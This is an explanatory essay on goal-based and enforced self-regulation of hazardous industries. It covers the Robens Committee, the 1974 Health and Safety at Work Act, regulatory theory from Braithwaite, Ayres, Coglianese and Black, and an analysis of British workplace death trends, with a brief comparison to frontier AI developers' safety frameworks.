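# Does goal-based self-regulation work for fast-moving hazardous technologies?

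## What is goal-based self-regulation?

Goal-based self-regulation is a way of governing dangerous work in which the law states a safety goal, the firm that creates the hazard decides how to meet it, and a public regulator checks the result and can punish the firm for falling short. Such law is called goal-based or goal-setting regulation. The usual alternative is prescriptive rules, which tell a firm exactly what to do, such as fitting a particular guard, using a particular grade of steel or inspecting the boiler every year. Britain moved most of its workplace safety law from prescriptive rules to goals in 1974, and the approach has since spread to offshore oil, chemicals, aviation, building and finance. The companies that build the most capable AI models now also write safety rules for themselves. This has revived the 1970s question of whether a legislature can safely leave the choice of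 precautions to the firm when the hazard changes faster than the law.

### The problem in 1970

In May 1970 the British government appointed a committee of seven to review safety and health at work. Its chairman was Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who had gone on to run the nationalised coal industry. The choice was contentious. David Ashton's *Why Robens?* (2022) recounts that an official tribunal had severely criticised Robens and his coal board after the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when a colliery waste tip slid onto a Welsh village.

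About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and half a million were being injured. The yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the Committee found no clear further fall during the 1960s, and it suspected that the old method had stopped making work safer.

The old method of regulating workplace safety was to pass a law after each disaster. In *Safety and Health at Work*, the Robens Committee (1972) counted nine main groups of statutes, ranging from factories and farms to explosives and nuclear installations. Nearly 500 subordinate instruments added detail, 107 of them issued since 1960 under the Factories Act alone. Five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement in England. At Dudgeons Wharf in London, a factory inspector was unsure which regulations covered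 the demolition of some old oil tanks and referred the question to his superiors. Two weeks later, before the question was settled, the site exploded. The Committee did not blame the legal muddle for the explosion, but it thought the inspector should have been asking who knew most about the danger.

For all this law, some five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, hospitals and schools among them. (Christopher Sirrs (2015), in *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of the Committee's thinking, puts the figure at eight million.)

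Much of the Committee's case was that regulation couldn't keep up with industry. Its members thought workplace safety problems were changing faster than before, with new chemicals arriving in growing numbers and firms storing flammable and explosive materials on a scale "undreamed of even a decade ago". Regulations under the main factory and office statutes took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Old regulations were also hard to remove. Still on the books were 1922 rules for chemical works, which predated the modern petrochemical plant, and 1921 rules for a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. The Committee called keeping this body of law up to date an "endless and increasingly hopeless" job.

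Its remedy was to put the objective in regulations that would stay the same, and the technical method in a separate document that experts could revise quickly. The Asbestos Regulations of 1969 already worked this way. They obliged employers to keep dangerous levels of dust away from workers, and a technical note from the Factory Inspectorate gave the numbers.

The Committee's second argument was that much of the law did not address the real causes of accidents, which it concluded lay in training, supervision and habits of work. Four-fifths of the accidents that factories reported were what inspectors called "common accidents", such as falls, collisions with objects and lifting mishaps. Perhaps one in six of these involved a breach of a specific regulation. Similarly, in a 1966 survey of 140 construction sites, inspectors could trace only 50 of 270 reportable accidents over six months to a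 clear breach.

The low share of accidents involving a breach is weaker evidence against the rules than it looks. A rule that works prevents the accidents it targets and leaves only the others in the statistics, so good rules would produce a low share just as irrelevant ones would. The Chief Inspector of Factories had made a similar point in his report for 1969, observing that physical safeguards were by then preventing most of the accidents they could prevent. The figures do support a narrower claim, that more rules of the same sort would have done little about the remaining accidents.

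The Committee recorded that accidents at power presses, in which workers often lost a hand or fingers, fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after Parliament brought in detailed regulations for those machines. It therefore still saw a use for prescriptive rules. Its test for choosing a regulation over a code of practice was whether the problem and the remedy could both be described precisely and were both likely to stay the same. Power presses easily meet this test, but a chemical process that the industry redesigns every few years does not.

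The Committee based all this on a theory about people, which drew the most criticism. It held that apathy was the main cause of accidents, and that a mass of detailed law made apathy worse by teaching managers and workers to think of safety as the inspector's business. Its most quoted conclusion was that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system". Contemporary critics such as Patrick Kinnersly replied that employers and workers do not have the same interest in safety, because it costs employers money. Trade unions had asked for more inspectors and higher fines, but the Committee quickly dismissed the idea, according to Ashton, who draws on Sirrs's archival research.

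### What the 1974 Act put in place

Parliament passed the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* two years later, and it is still the main British law on the subject. Its central provision is a general duty on every employer to look after the health, safety and welfare of its staff while they work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act lists matters this duty covers, including machinery, systems of work and the handling of substances, but it does not specify what makes a machine safe. Other sections impose duties towards non-employees, such as contractors and members of the public.

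Around that duty the Act built some machinery, which Kevin Myers (2022), in *Unravelling the maze*, has matched to the Committee's recommendations one by one:

- Employers must write down a safety policy and show it to their staff. The regulator at first refused to publish a template, because it believed that the value lay in the thinking and feared that firms would copy out the paperwork.
- Employers must consult workers about safety. Regulations of 1977 and 1996 spelled this out for workplaces with and without a recognised union.
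- The regulator can approve codes of practice, which set out a good method in detail. A firm may use another method, but if it ends up in court and has not followed the code, it has to show that it met the law some other way.
- A director or manager whose consent or neglect led to an offence is personally liable alongside the company.

The Committee recommended that companies publish their accident figures in their annual reports. The Act allowed ministers to require this, but no minister ever did, and Parliament repealed the power in 1985.

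Two linked bodies replaced the scattered inspectorates. The Health and Safety Commission made policy, and employers and unions each nominated three of its members. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) employed the inspectors. The Act barred the Commission from involvement in individual enforcement decisions. Because industry had seats on the Commission, this was a sensible precaution against regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The two bodies merged in 2009.

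Breach of the general duties is a crime. The Committee found that prosecution under the old law was rare and feeble. Factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine was £40. The Committee recommended keeping the criminal courts for flagrant or reckless cases, with much heavier fines, and giving inspectors two quicker tools for the rest. Since 1974, inspectors have been able to issue improvement notices, which require a firm to fix a fault by a set date, and prohibition notices, which require it to stop the dangerous activity, immediately if necessary.

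The term "Robens-style regime" refers to this combination of broad duties on those who create risks, codes of practice, worker consultation and a single inspectorate with power to punish. British law has always included more than this. The Committee wanted licensing for the most hazardous sites, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, where it thought a general duty and occasional visits were too little. HSE says the law still sets specific requirements for some higher-risk work, and that certain activities of special public concern need its consent.

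### How much safety is "reasonably practicable"?

The general duty requires firms to do what is "reasonably practicable". This standard is lower than perfect safety, which would be impossible to achieve, but higher than whatever a firm finds convenient, which would make the duty meaningless. HSE's *The law* describes the test as balancing the level of risk against the money, time or trouble needed to control it.

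The balance is deliberately weighted towards safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer must therefore take a precaution even if it costs a little more than it is worth. Engineers often express this by multiplying the benefit by a "disproportion factor" before comparing it with the cost. Neither the Act nor the judgment gives a value for this factor.

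Take a storage tank with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill ten people. Over the tank's remaining life of 20 years, the expected number of deaths is

20 × 1/1,000 × 10 = 0.2.

A new shut-off system would halve the chance of fire and so prevent 0.1 expected deaths. If the firm values preventing one death at £2 million, the system's benefit is £200,000. (For simplicity, this leaves out injuries and property damage.) If the system costs £500,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But with a disproportion factor of 3, the firm must spend up to 3 × £200,000 = £600,000, so it has to install the system. If the system cost £2 million, ten times the benefit, the firm could lawfully decline to install it.

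This result depends on the estimated yearly chance of fire. If the firm's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, the benefit drops to £20,000, the £500,000 system costs 25 times its benefit, and the firm has no duty to install it. For a kind of tank that industry has used for fifty years, records of past fires constrain such estimates. A new technology may have no such records, and the firm making the estimate is usually the one that would have to pay for the precaution.

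Inspectors rarely do this calculation for everyday risks. They check whether the firm has followed accepted good practice, such as an approved code. This is quicker and harder to manipulate, but it works only where accepted good practice exists.

### Four types of safety regulation

"Goal-based" and "prescriptive" are loose labels that regulators have used inconsistently. The American pipeline regulator described some of its rules as "performance-based" even though they required no particular performance. It asked the US National Academies for advice, and the resulting report, the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), sorts regulations by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one component of the danger or the risk as a whole.

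| | One component | The whole risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Install a particular type of valve | Set up and follow a safety management programme |
| **End** | Show that everyone can leave the building within a set time | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The valve rule is prescriptive in the usual sense, and the evacuation rule is what most people mean by "performance-based". A duty to run a safety programme is management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. The fourth type is a general duty, which specifies only the final outcome.

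The 1974 Act combines two of these. Its main duty is a general duty, qualified by "reasonably practicable", while the requirement for a written safety policy is a small piece of management-based regulation. The distinction matters because a duty to write a plan is easily mistaken for a duty to be safe. Several members of the American committee began their work believing that rules requiring safety management systems also required certain safety outcomes, and found they were wrong. A firm that studies its risks, writes its plan and carries it out has met a management-based duty whatever its accident record, because the duty covers only how the firm manages its risks.

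A regulator would settle for that mostly because results are hard to observe when the feared event is rare. If one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance, an inspector who watches both for 20 years has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no disaster at the first and an 82 per cent chance of seeing none at the second. Although the second plant is ten times as dangerous, their records will most likely be identical. The regulator also can't easily write a specific rule for each danger, because in a complex plant the danger often comes from combinations of small faults peculiar to that site. Requiring the firm to look for them is a reasonable second best.

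The Transportation Research Board suggests partly addressing the problem by collecting data on precursor events, the near misses and small failures that signal a higher chance of disaster and happen often enough to count. The Board doubts that these events track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as a legal limit, but regulators can at least use them to judge whether a safety programme is having any effect. The Board also warns that management-based rules will work poorly where firms lack the skill to analyse their own risks or the regulator lacks the skill to judge the analysis.

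### Who writes the rule, who approves it and who punishes a breach?

The word "self-regulation" is confusing because it covers arrangements with very different legal backing. The Robens Committee used it for firms and workers managing their own safety under a legal duty, and denied that it was proposing "a slacker approach". Others use it for promises that nobody can enforce. Three questions separate these cases, and a firm that stores chlorine can illustrate them.

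Under goal-based law, Parliament sets the goal and the firm chooses its own tanks, alarms and procedures. In most workplaces nobody has to approve those choices in advance. An inspector who finds them inadequate can serve a notice, and a court can punish the firm for missing the goal.

Under enforced self-regulation, the firm writes detailed chlorine rules for its own site and submits them to a public authority, which approves them or sends them back. Approved rules are binding, and the authority can punish the firm for breaking one even if no chlorine escapes.

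Under voluntary self-regulation, the firm or its trade association writes the rules, and the firm may change them when it likes. No public authority approves the rules or can punish a breach, although customers, insurers and newspapers sometimes penalize a firm for one.

A document can move from one category to another even if its text stays the same. For example, an industry code on chlorine storage is voluntary when the trade association publishes it. Once the British regulator approves it under the 1974 Act, prosecutors can use it in court as evidence of what the law requires.

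Several high-hazard industries also use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The firm writes it, and in the stricter regimes work cannot begin until the regulator accepts it.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a document in which such a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes and approves the framework itself. Whether anyone outside the company can punish a breach depends on where the company operates and what the framework says.

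## When should letting firms write their own safety rules work?

The main argument for letting firms write their own safety rules is that they know their hazards better than any regulator does. The criminologist John Braithwaite made the classic version of this argument in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives. At one American drug company's Australian factory, head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors could also do things that officials could not. One quality manager, who suspected his laboratory was ignoring bad results, slipped weak samples into the tests to see whether anyone would report them.

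Self-regulation can also reach more firms. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members. The following year government inspectors inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association.

But Braithwaite pointed out that firms that are more able to regulate themselves are "not necessarily more willing". He thought that, if left alone, they would stop the violations that cost them money and ignore most of the others.

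### Braithwaite's scheme and its weaknesses

His remedy was enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The legislature sets minimum standards for these rules. The scheme depends on a compliance group inside the firm. If management overrules the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors spend most of their time auditing the group instead of the factory floor.

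Braithwaite expected rules written by firms to keep up with new hazards. When research identifies a new industrial carcinogen, a general regulation can take years to draft because every affected industry objects to something different. Under his scheme, all companies would have to write new rules immediately. Willing companies would follow theirs while the regulator argued with the rest, and a change for one company would set no precedent for another.

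Parts of the scheme already existed in American coal mining, where companies wrote their own plans for holding up mine roofs and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sent a mine official to prison for sixty days for departing from the approved plan. Officials said that they could approve most plans in a couple of working days, but that an innovative one could take thirty. Most approvals were quick because mines were fairly alike. If every firm's plan is innovative, approval will be slow or superficial.

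Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses of his own idea, and he had replies to six of them:

- Regulators would have to approve many more rules. He guessed that savings on enforcement would cover the cost.
- Companies would face delay and paperwork, but they would also have one rulebook to follow instead of two.
- Courts might refuse to treat private rules as law, although some had already done so.
- Different rules for different firms might weaken the law's moral force. He thought firm minimum standards and more convictions would protect it.
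- Corporations might gain power over their employees. He answered that they already made such rules, and that his scheme would add a government veto.
- Managers often struggle to make workers follow a company rule. Under his scheme they could say that the state was behind it.

The other three are harder to answer. The scheme could make regulatory capture worse, because national campaigners who would fight a weak national standard may never notice a weak permit for one factory. To prevent this, Braithwaite relied on minimum standards and on local people, such as the miners whose protests had reversed some roof-plan approvals. Companies would also write loopholes into their own rules. He conceded there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies find loopholes in government rules too.

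Finally, nobody could guarantee the compliance group's independence, since managers can always cut its budget or give it worse offices. Braithwaite replied that he had seen such groups in drug companies win arguments against executives. This is reasonable evidence for drug companies, whose customers complain about bad batches, but weaker evidence for a firm whose failures would be rare and hard to see in advance.

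### When are the alternatives worse?

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, asked when a regulator should prefer to regulate a firm's planning. If the regulator can easily measure the harm a firm does, it should set a limit and let the firm decide how to meet it. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can specify the equipment. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither is true. Technology that changes quickly counts as varied even if every firm uses the same kind, because a good equipment rule may be out of date within a year. Management-based regulation therefore suits a fast-moving hazard that rarely causes a disaster, since its harm is hard to measure and its technology is not stable.

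This is an argument that the alternatives are worse, but the firms' plans may still be poor. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits "just potential" until a regulator can get firms to plan for the public's interests and carry out those plans. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubted that this approach would produce results reliable enough to make it society's main way of protecting the environment.

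### Why would a firm ignore a hazard it understands?

Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would do harm H, of which the firm would bear a share s, and other people would bear the rest. On average, the precaution saves the firm d × s × H. If the firm cares only about money, it will act unprompted when

d × s × H > C.

Society as a whole gains from the precaution when

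d × H > C.

If C falls between these two amounts, the firm can know all about the hazard and still lose money by dealing with it.

For example, suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and the firm would bear a fifth of it. A $50 million precaution would cut the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000.

- The firm's expected gain is 0.001 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $20 million.
- Society's expected gain is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

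The precaution is worth twice its cost, but the firm would be $30 million worse off for taking it.

A fine for leaving out the precaution can close this gap. If the regulator detects and punishes the omission with probability p, and the fine is F, the expected fine is p × F, which has to reach $30 million. If p is 0.5, a $60 million fine is enough, but if p is 0.05, the fine has to be $600 million.

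Fining the firm after a disaster is much less practical. The precaution lowers the chance of such a fine by only 1 in 1,000, so the fine would have to be $30 billion. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying that much has little reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay.

The regulator also needs a fair estimate of d. If the true value is below 0.0005, the precaution isn't worth $50 million to society, so a firm that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to argue for a low number. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of environmental enforcement, names poor information, limits on penalties and evasion by firms as the regulator's main difficulties.

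Coglianese and Lazer add that a penalty can discourage a firm from looking for hazards. In their example, a study of the firm's operations has a 10 per cent chance of finding a $1 million saving. It also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a precaution that would help only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to take at a cost of $2 million. The study's expected value to the firm is $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, before paying for the study itself. The law therefore has to require the analysis as well as the precautions, and someone has to check that the firm did the analysis honestly.

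### Reputation, liability and professional norms

The model treats liability as a fixed part of s, although courts can raise it. If the firm in the example had to bear half the harm, it would break even on the precaution without any fine. But liability affects only the people who know about the risk. Braithwaite describes how Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year from the chemical Kepone, while illegally discharging it into the James River cost the company almost $30 million. Stopping would have been more profitable, but the chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke.

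The model also leaves out motives other than money. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) report in *Responsive Regulation* that executives whose companies had been through scandals cared deeply about their reputation, even though the publicity had seldom seriously damaged profits. Nursing-home managers often agreed to expensive changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, saying that it was the law or that it was best for the residents.

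People have reason to tell an interviewer they are responsible, and Ayres and Braithwaite often heard this from people whose actions didn't match. They still concluded that responsibility and cost are both real motives, often in the same person. Firms that are calculating the cost will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of people who were trying to comply.

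### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was the enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion, which forms the wide base because it should settle most cases. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator eases off. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat.

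Regulators need the middle steps because they seldom dare to use a drastic penalty. If a broadcasting regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, the owners know it won't do so over a minor breach. In the incentive model, the penalty F is then huge, but its probability p is close to zero. Escalation also discourages stalling, because a firm can often save money by haggling over compliance unless haggling brings bigger penalties and more inspections.

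A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, and then to conventional regulation with increasingly automatic punishment. The threat of escalation gives trade associations a reason to discipline their members.

Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that regulators with the heaviest sanctions would need to use them least. Their evidence included a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. But the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals, so the agencies may have held back because they were timid, not because firms feared them. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists later studies that he counts as support, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime.

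Moving up the pyramid also takes time. It suits a firm that commits a series of small breaches, because the regulator can respond to each one. If the first serious breach could be a disaster, the regulator has to escalate when precautions are missing, before anyone is hurt.

Ayres and Braithwaite noticed another problem. Cooperation grows when the same inspectors deal with the same few firms year after year, but so do capture and corruption. They therefore wanted to bring in a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, with three rights:

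- to see all the information the regulator sees;
- to sit in on negotiations between the regulator and the firm;
- to sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator.

A firm could also capture the group, so they wanted rival groups to compete for its place. They described their case as purely theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that they underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals were therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

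### Black's paradoxes

Financial regulators developed a similar approach, principles-based regulation, which relies on broad duties such as treating customers fairly. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examined its use by Britain's Financial Services Authority.

One of her cases shows why general principles appeal to regulators facing something new. Five Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They broke no detailed rule, because nobody had imagined the trade. The Authority still fined the bank £4 million and took its £9.96 million profit, because the bank had breached two general principles about care and risk management. The principles allowed the Authority to punish the trade, but only after it had disrupted several markets.

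Black also identified seven paradoxes:

- Principles can make the law's aim clearer to some readers and its meaning less clear to others, especially lawyers.
- Stating a rule's purpose can help the regulator and the firm communicate, but can also hinder them.
- Firms gain freedom to innovate, but may become more cautious because they don't know what the regulator will accept.
- Regulators gain flexibility, but may also turn cautious, particularly when politicians won't support tough enforcement.
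- The approach relies on firms' compliance departments and can overload them if they are weak.
- It can encourage an ethical culture, but it also makes firms ration their compliance effort according to risk, which can stunt that culture.
- It can build trust between regulator and firm, but it works only where some trust already exists.

Black takes the third paradox from Schwarcz, who argued in *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008) that anyone facing unpredictable liability will choose the most conservative reading of a principle and in effect treat it as a rule. Black adds that if a regulator punishes every breach, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves.

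This seems to conflict with the incentive model, which requires a substantial expected penalty. The two are compatible only if the penalty is predictable, so that the firm and the regulator broadly agree beforehand on what counts as a breach.

### The six conditions

These arguments suggest six conditions under which a firm can safely choose its own precautions. None of the authors gives exactly this list.

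1. A capable firm. The firm needs people who can find and analyse its hazards. Braithwaite thought that small businesses could not support an independent compliance group and would still need direct government inspection. A firm without the skill will write a plan that misses the hazards that matter.

2. A motive to act. Penalties, liability, reputation or professional norms must make the precaution worth taking. This follows from the incentive model and from Ayres and Braithwaite's account of mixed motives. Without a motive, the firm will leave known hazards alone or avoid looking for them.

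3. Accepted good practice. Black argues that a rule is certain when the people applying it share an understanding of what it means, however it is worded. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the criteria are vague, inspectors can't enforce them consistently and some will let firms exploit the ambiguity. This condition is hard to meet when technology changes quickly, because practice has little time to settle.

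4. A competent regulator with access. Coglianese and Lazer say the regulator must be able to see the firm's data, judge whether the plan fits the data and check that the firm carries it out. American food regulators struggled with this when they began requiring processors to write their own hazard plans. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the product line it had come to inspect wasn't running. Three years in, most of the processors' plans still broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plans.

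5. An independent voice. Someone who does not answer to the firm's management must have the information and the standing to object. Braithwaite gave this job to the compliance director and Ayres and Braithwaite to a public-interest group, while the Robens Committee relied on consulting workers. Otherwise the firm and the regulator can settle on weak precautions without anyone noticing.

6. Feedback from precursor events. Near misses and early warnings have to reach people who can act on them. The theorists say least about this condition, and the strongest support comes from the Transportation Research Board's advice to collect such data. Braithwaite does give an example of what happens without it. Two companies tested a competitor's drug, MER/29, and found it dangerous. Because the industry had no shared body to receive the results, they told only the manufacturer, which ignored them. He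 also describes how the drug company SmithKline found contamination in its own nasal sprays and recalled 1.2 million bottles, only for the government to issue a press release implying that its inspectors had forced the recall. SmithKline's executives said this left them terribly discouraged, and a firm treated that way may be slower to report the next problem.

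## Did the Robens reforms make British workplaces safer?

British workplaces have become far safer since 1974, and the Robens reforms probably contributed. It is hard to tell how much, because the death rate was already falling before the 1974 Act, it fell about as quickly in several countries with different laws, and over the same decades employment shifted from mines and factories to offices and shops.

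### The record of deaths

In the early 1900s about 4,400 employees a year died from injuries at work, according to HSE. The modern official series begins in 1974 with 651 deaths, a figure quoted by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* gives 495 deaths for 1981 and 223 for 2004/05. The 2026 edition gives a provisional 126 for the year to March 2026, the lowest number outside the pandemic years and a rate of 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers.

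Before 1981 the authorities received reports only of employees' deaths, so the series left out the self-employed. Statista's *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023), which uses HSE data, shows deaths rising from 440 in 1980 to 495 in 1981, and the wider coverage probably explains much of that jump. The drop from 651 to 126 therefore slightly understates the improvement. The Robens Committee's figure of about 1,000 deaths a year came from the working records of several inspectorates, so the gap between 1,000 and 651 is not good evidence of a sudden improvement. The modern figures leave out deaths from disease and most deaths in road, air and sea travel.

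After adjusting for the change in coverage and the growth of the workforce, Spence (2022, *Reflections on Robens*) found that the death rate fell by 88 per cent between the mid-1970s and 2019/20, an average of 4.8 per cent a year. Most of the fall happened before about 2010. HSE used to describe the rate since then as "broadly flat", but after updating its statistical model in 2026, it now describes the rate as still falling, but more slowly.

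Many of the remaining deaths happen where there is little organisation for self-regulation to build on. The death rate in farming, forestry and fishing is 21 times the average. The self-employed make up about 15 per cent of the workforce but a third of the deaths. Their death rate is three times that of employees, and it is generally higher within each main industry, so dangerous trades explain only part of the difference. A self-employed roofer has no safety department or safety representative. HSE's figures can't establish that the lack of such support causes the higher death rate, but they are consistent with Braithwaite's view that small businesses need more direct inspection.

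### How much of the fall came from the Act?

The TUC estimates that there have been at least 14,000 fewer deaths since the Act became law. Crediting the Act with all of them assumes that deaths would otherwise have stopped falling. The Robens Committee suspected a plateau, but tables in its own report show, as Spence points out, that deaths among employees fell by about a third during the 1960s, which works out at 3.5 per cent a year.

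If the death rate had kept falling at 3.5 per cent a year, it would have been about 80 per cent lower by 2019/20. It was actually 88 per cent lower, roughly 40 per cent below the old trend. The reforms' effect could be larger than this gap, because progress often slows once the easy improvements are made, or smaller, because many other things changed after 1974. The comparison is also rough because the 1960s figures are raw counts for a narrower group of workers.

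Other countries offer a second comparison. Spence collected death rates for large industrial economies with at least 25 years of reasonably consistent data:

| Country | Period | Average yearly change in death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990–2015 | −7.2% |
| Great Britain | 1974–2019/20 | −4.8% |
| Poland | 1975–2015 | −4.7% |
| Canada | 1985–2018 | −4.6% |
| Spain | 1980–2019 | −4.5% |
| France | 1974–2015 | −4.4% |
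| Japan | 1979–2020 | −4.2% |
| United States | 1992–2018 | −1.1% |

Poland, a communist state until 1989, almost matched Britain. If the Act had transformed British safety, one would expect a bigger gap.

The figures for non-fatal injuries support the reforms more strongly than the death counts do. The British rate fell by 4.0 per cent a year from 1986/87, faster than in the United States (3.0 per cent), France (2.4 per cent) and Spain (2.0 per cent), but slower than in Germany (4.4 per cent). Reported accidents in Britain had been rising slightly in the 1960s. But the injury figures are less reliable than the death counts, because employers fail to report many injuries and Spence had to join two sources to get a long series.

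All these comparisons assume that the other countries had different regimes, but Spence did not examine their laws. In 1989 a European directive required employers in the European Community to manage safety systematically, assess their risks and consult their workers. Britain already had the 1974 Act, but ministers still had to make more precise regulations to comply. Similar trends across Europe could therefore mean that the law made little difference, or that much of Europe ended up with similar law. The directive may also have caused some of Britain's improvement since the early 1990s.

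Britain has one of the lowest work-related death rates in the world. HSE's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026) used a model to compare Britain's rate with those of 35 other countries, allowing for the size and industrial mix of each workforce. The data covered 2012 to 2023 at most. Only the Netherlands had a lower rate. Six countries had similar rates, and most of the others had higher ones. HSE had to add road deaths to the British figures because other countries count them, and it left out Germany and Canada for lack of suitable data. When it published the results, HSE (2026) warned that they were estimates and should not be used to rank the other countries.

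This is good evidence that Britain is a safe place to work, but weak evidence that the Act is the reason. Before the Act, Britain already compared well with other countries in the Robens report's tables, though these covered only manufacturing. HSE also found few significant differences between the British trend and the trends elsewhere when it modelled them.

### The decline of dangerous jobs

In the late 1960s about 150 workers a year died in mining and quarrying, roughly as many as died in all British industries in the late 2010s. Manufacturing employed 27 per cent of British workers in 1974 and under 8 per cent by 2016. The overall injury rate would have fallen even if every job had stayed as dangerous as before.

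Davies and Jones (2005), in *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, estimated how much the changing mix of occupations reduced non-fatal injury rates. Between 1986 and 2003, the rates of major injuries and of injuries causing more than three days' absence fell by about a third. The change in occupations alone would have cut them by about 20 per cent, or about 60 per cent of the actual fall. Everything else, including better safety practice, accounts for the remaining 40 per cent.

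Their second test found even less evidence of better practice. Using survey data for 1993 to 2004, they predicted injury rates from workers' occupations, hours, length of service and other characteristics. The predictions followed the actual rates closely, and no industry improved more than expected from the changes in its workforce. They also found that major injuries were 11 to 12 per cent more common in a boom than in a recession, apparently because firms hire more new staff, who are more likely to get hurt. Davies and Jones therefore doubted that injury rates were a fair measure of the regulator's performance. Neither test covers the first twelve years of the Act, when its effect could have been larger.

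Spence argues that the decline of industry can't explain why Britain's workplace safety record compares well with those of other countries, because those countries lost industrial jobs too. I'm not sure this is right about non-fatal injuries.

Among the three countries for which Spence gives both figures, Germany moved out of industry fastest and cut these injuries fastest, followed by Britain and then the United States. A comparison of three countries over different periods is weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the mix of jobs mattered a great deal.

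The effects of technology and medicine are harder to separate from those of the reforms. A machine that replaces a dangerous manual job appears in the statistics as a change of occupation, whether the employer bought it to save money or to comply with the law. Better emergency care turns some deaths into serious injuries. Spence suggested construction for a future study. It would make a useful test because its share of employment has hardly changed since 1974.

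Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, concluded that the reforms contributed to the fall in injuries, especially non-fatal ones. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence if it isn't taken to mean that the reforms caused most of the fall.

### What the death count leaves out

HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer. That is about a hundred times the number of workers who die from injuries.

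These diseases can take decades to appear. Deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, rose about tenfold between 1974 and 2012, while deaths from injury fell steeply. In 2024 mesothelioma killed 2,146 people, many of whom had breathed in the asbestos before the 1980s. The rise therefore mostly reflects older working conditions and can't all be blamed on the 1974 Act. Because of the delay, a firm could have had an excellent injury record in 1975 while exposing its workers to something that would kill them in 2005.

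The Robens report devoted a single paragraph to industrial disease statistics. Data on work-related illness in general go back only to 1990 and are mixed. By 2019/20 the rate of muscle and joint disorders had halved, while the rate of stress, depression and anxiety had more than doubled, perhaps partly because people had become more willing to report it. Spence found no basis for judging whether the reforms had improved workers' health.

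Spence also left rare disasters out of the analysis, because judging the regime's effect on them would require data on precursor events, such as offshore oil and gas leaks.

### How self-regulation worked inside firms

*The role and effectiveness of safety representatives* (Walters, Nichols and colleagues, 2005) summarises a 1988 study by Sandra Dawson and colleagues of self-regulation in construction, chemicals and retailing. Dawson and colleagues found that self-regulation could work locally if firms put enough resources into it and the state backed it with national standards and enforcement. But performance had deteriorated since 1981, in sectors marked by small firms, subcontracting, low pay and weak unions. They concluded that employers would develop the knowledge, capacity and willingness to regulate themselves only if someone seriously held them to account.

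The Act's main internal check on employers was the safety representative. Under 1977 regulations, a recognised union can appoint representatives who inspect the workplace, investigate accidents and complaints, and take paid time off to do so. If two of them ask for a safety committee, the employer must set one up.

For years, the best-known evidence that involving workers in safety reduced injuries was a 1995 study by Barry Reilly and colleagues, based on a 1990 survey of 432 private manufacturing workplaces. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting anyone, and 5.7 fewer where there was a dedicated safety committee and unions chose all its employee members. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and ministers repeatedly cited the study as showing that union safety committees halved injuries.

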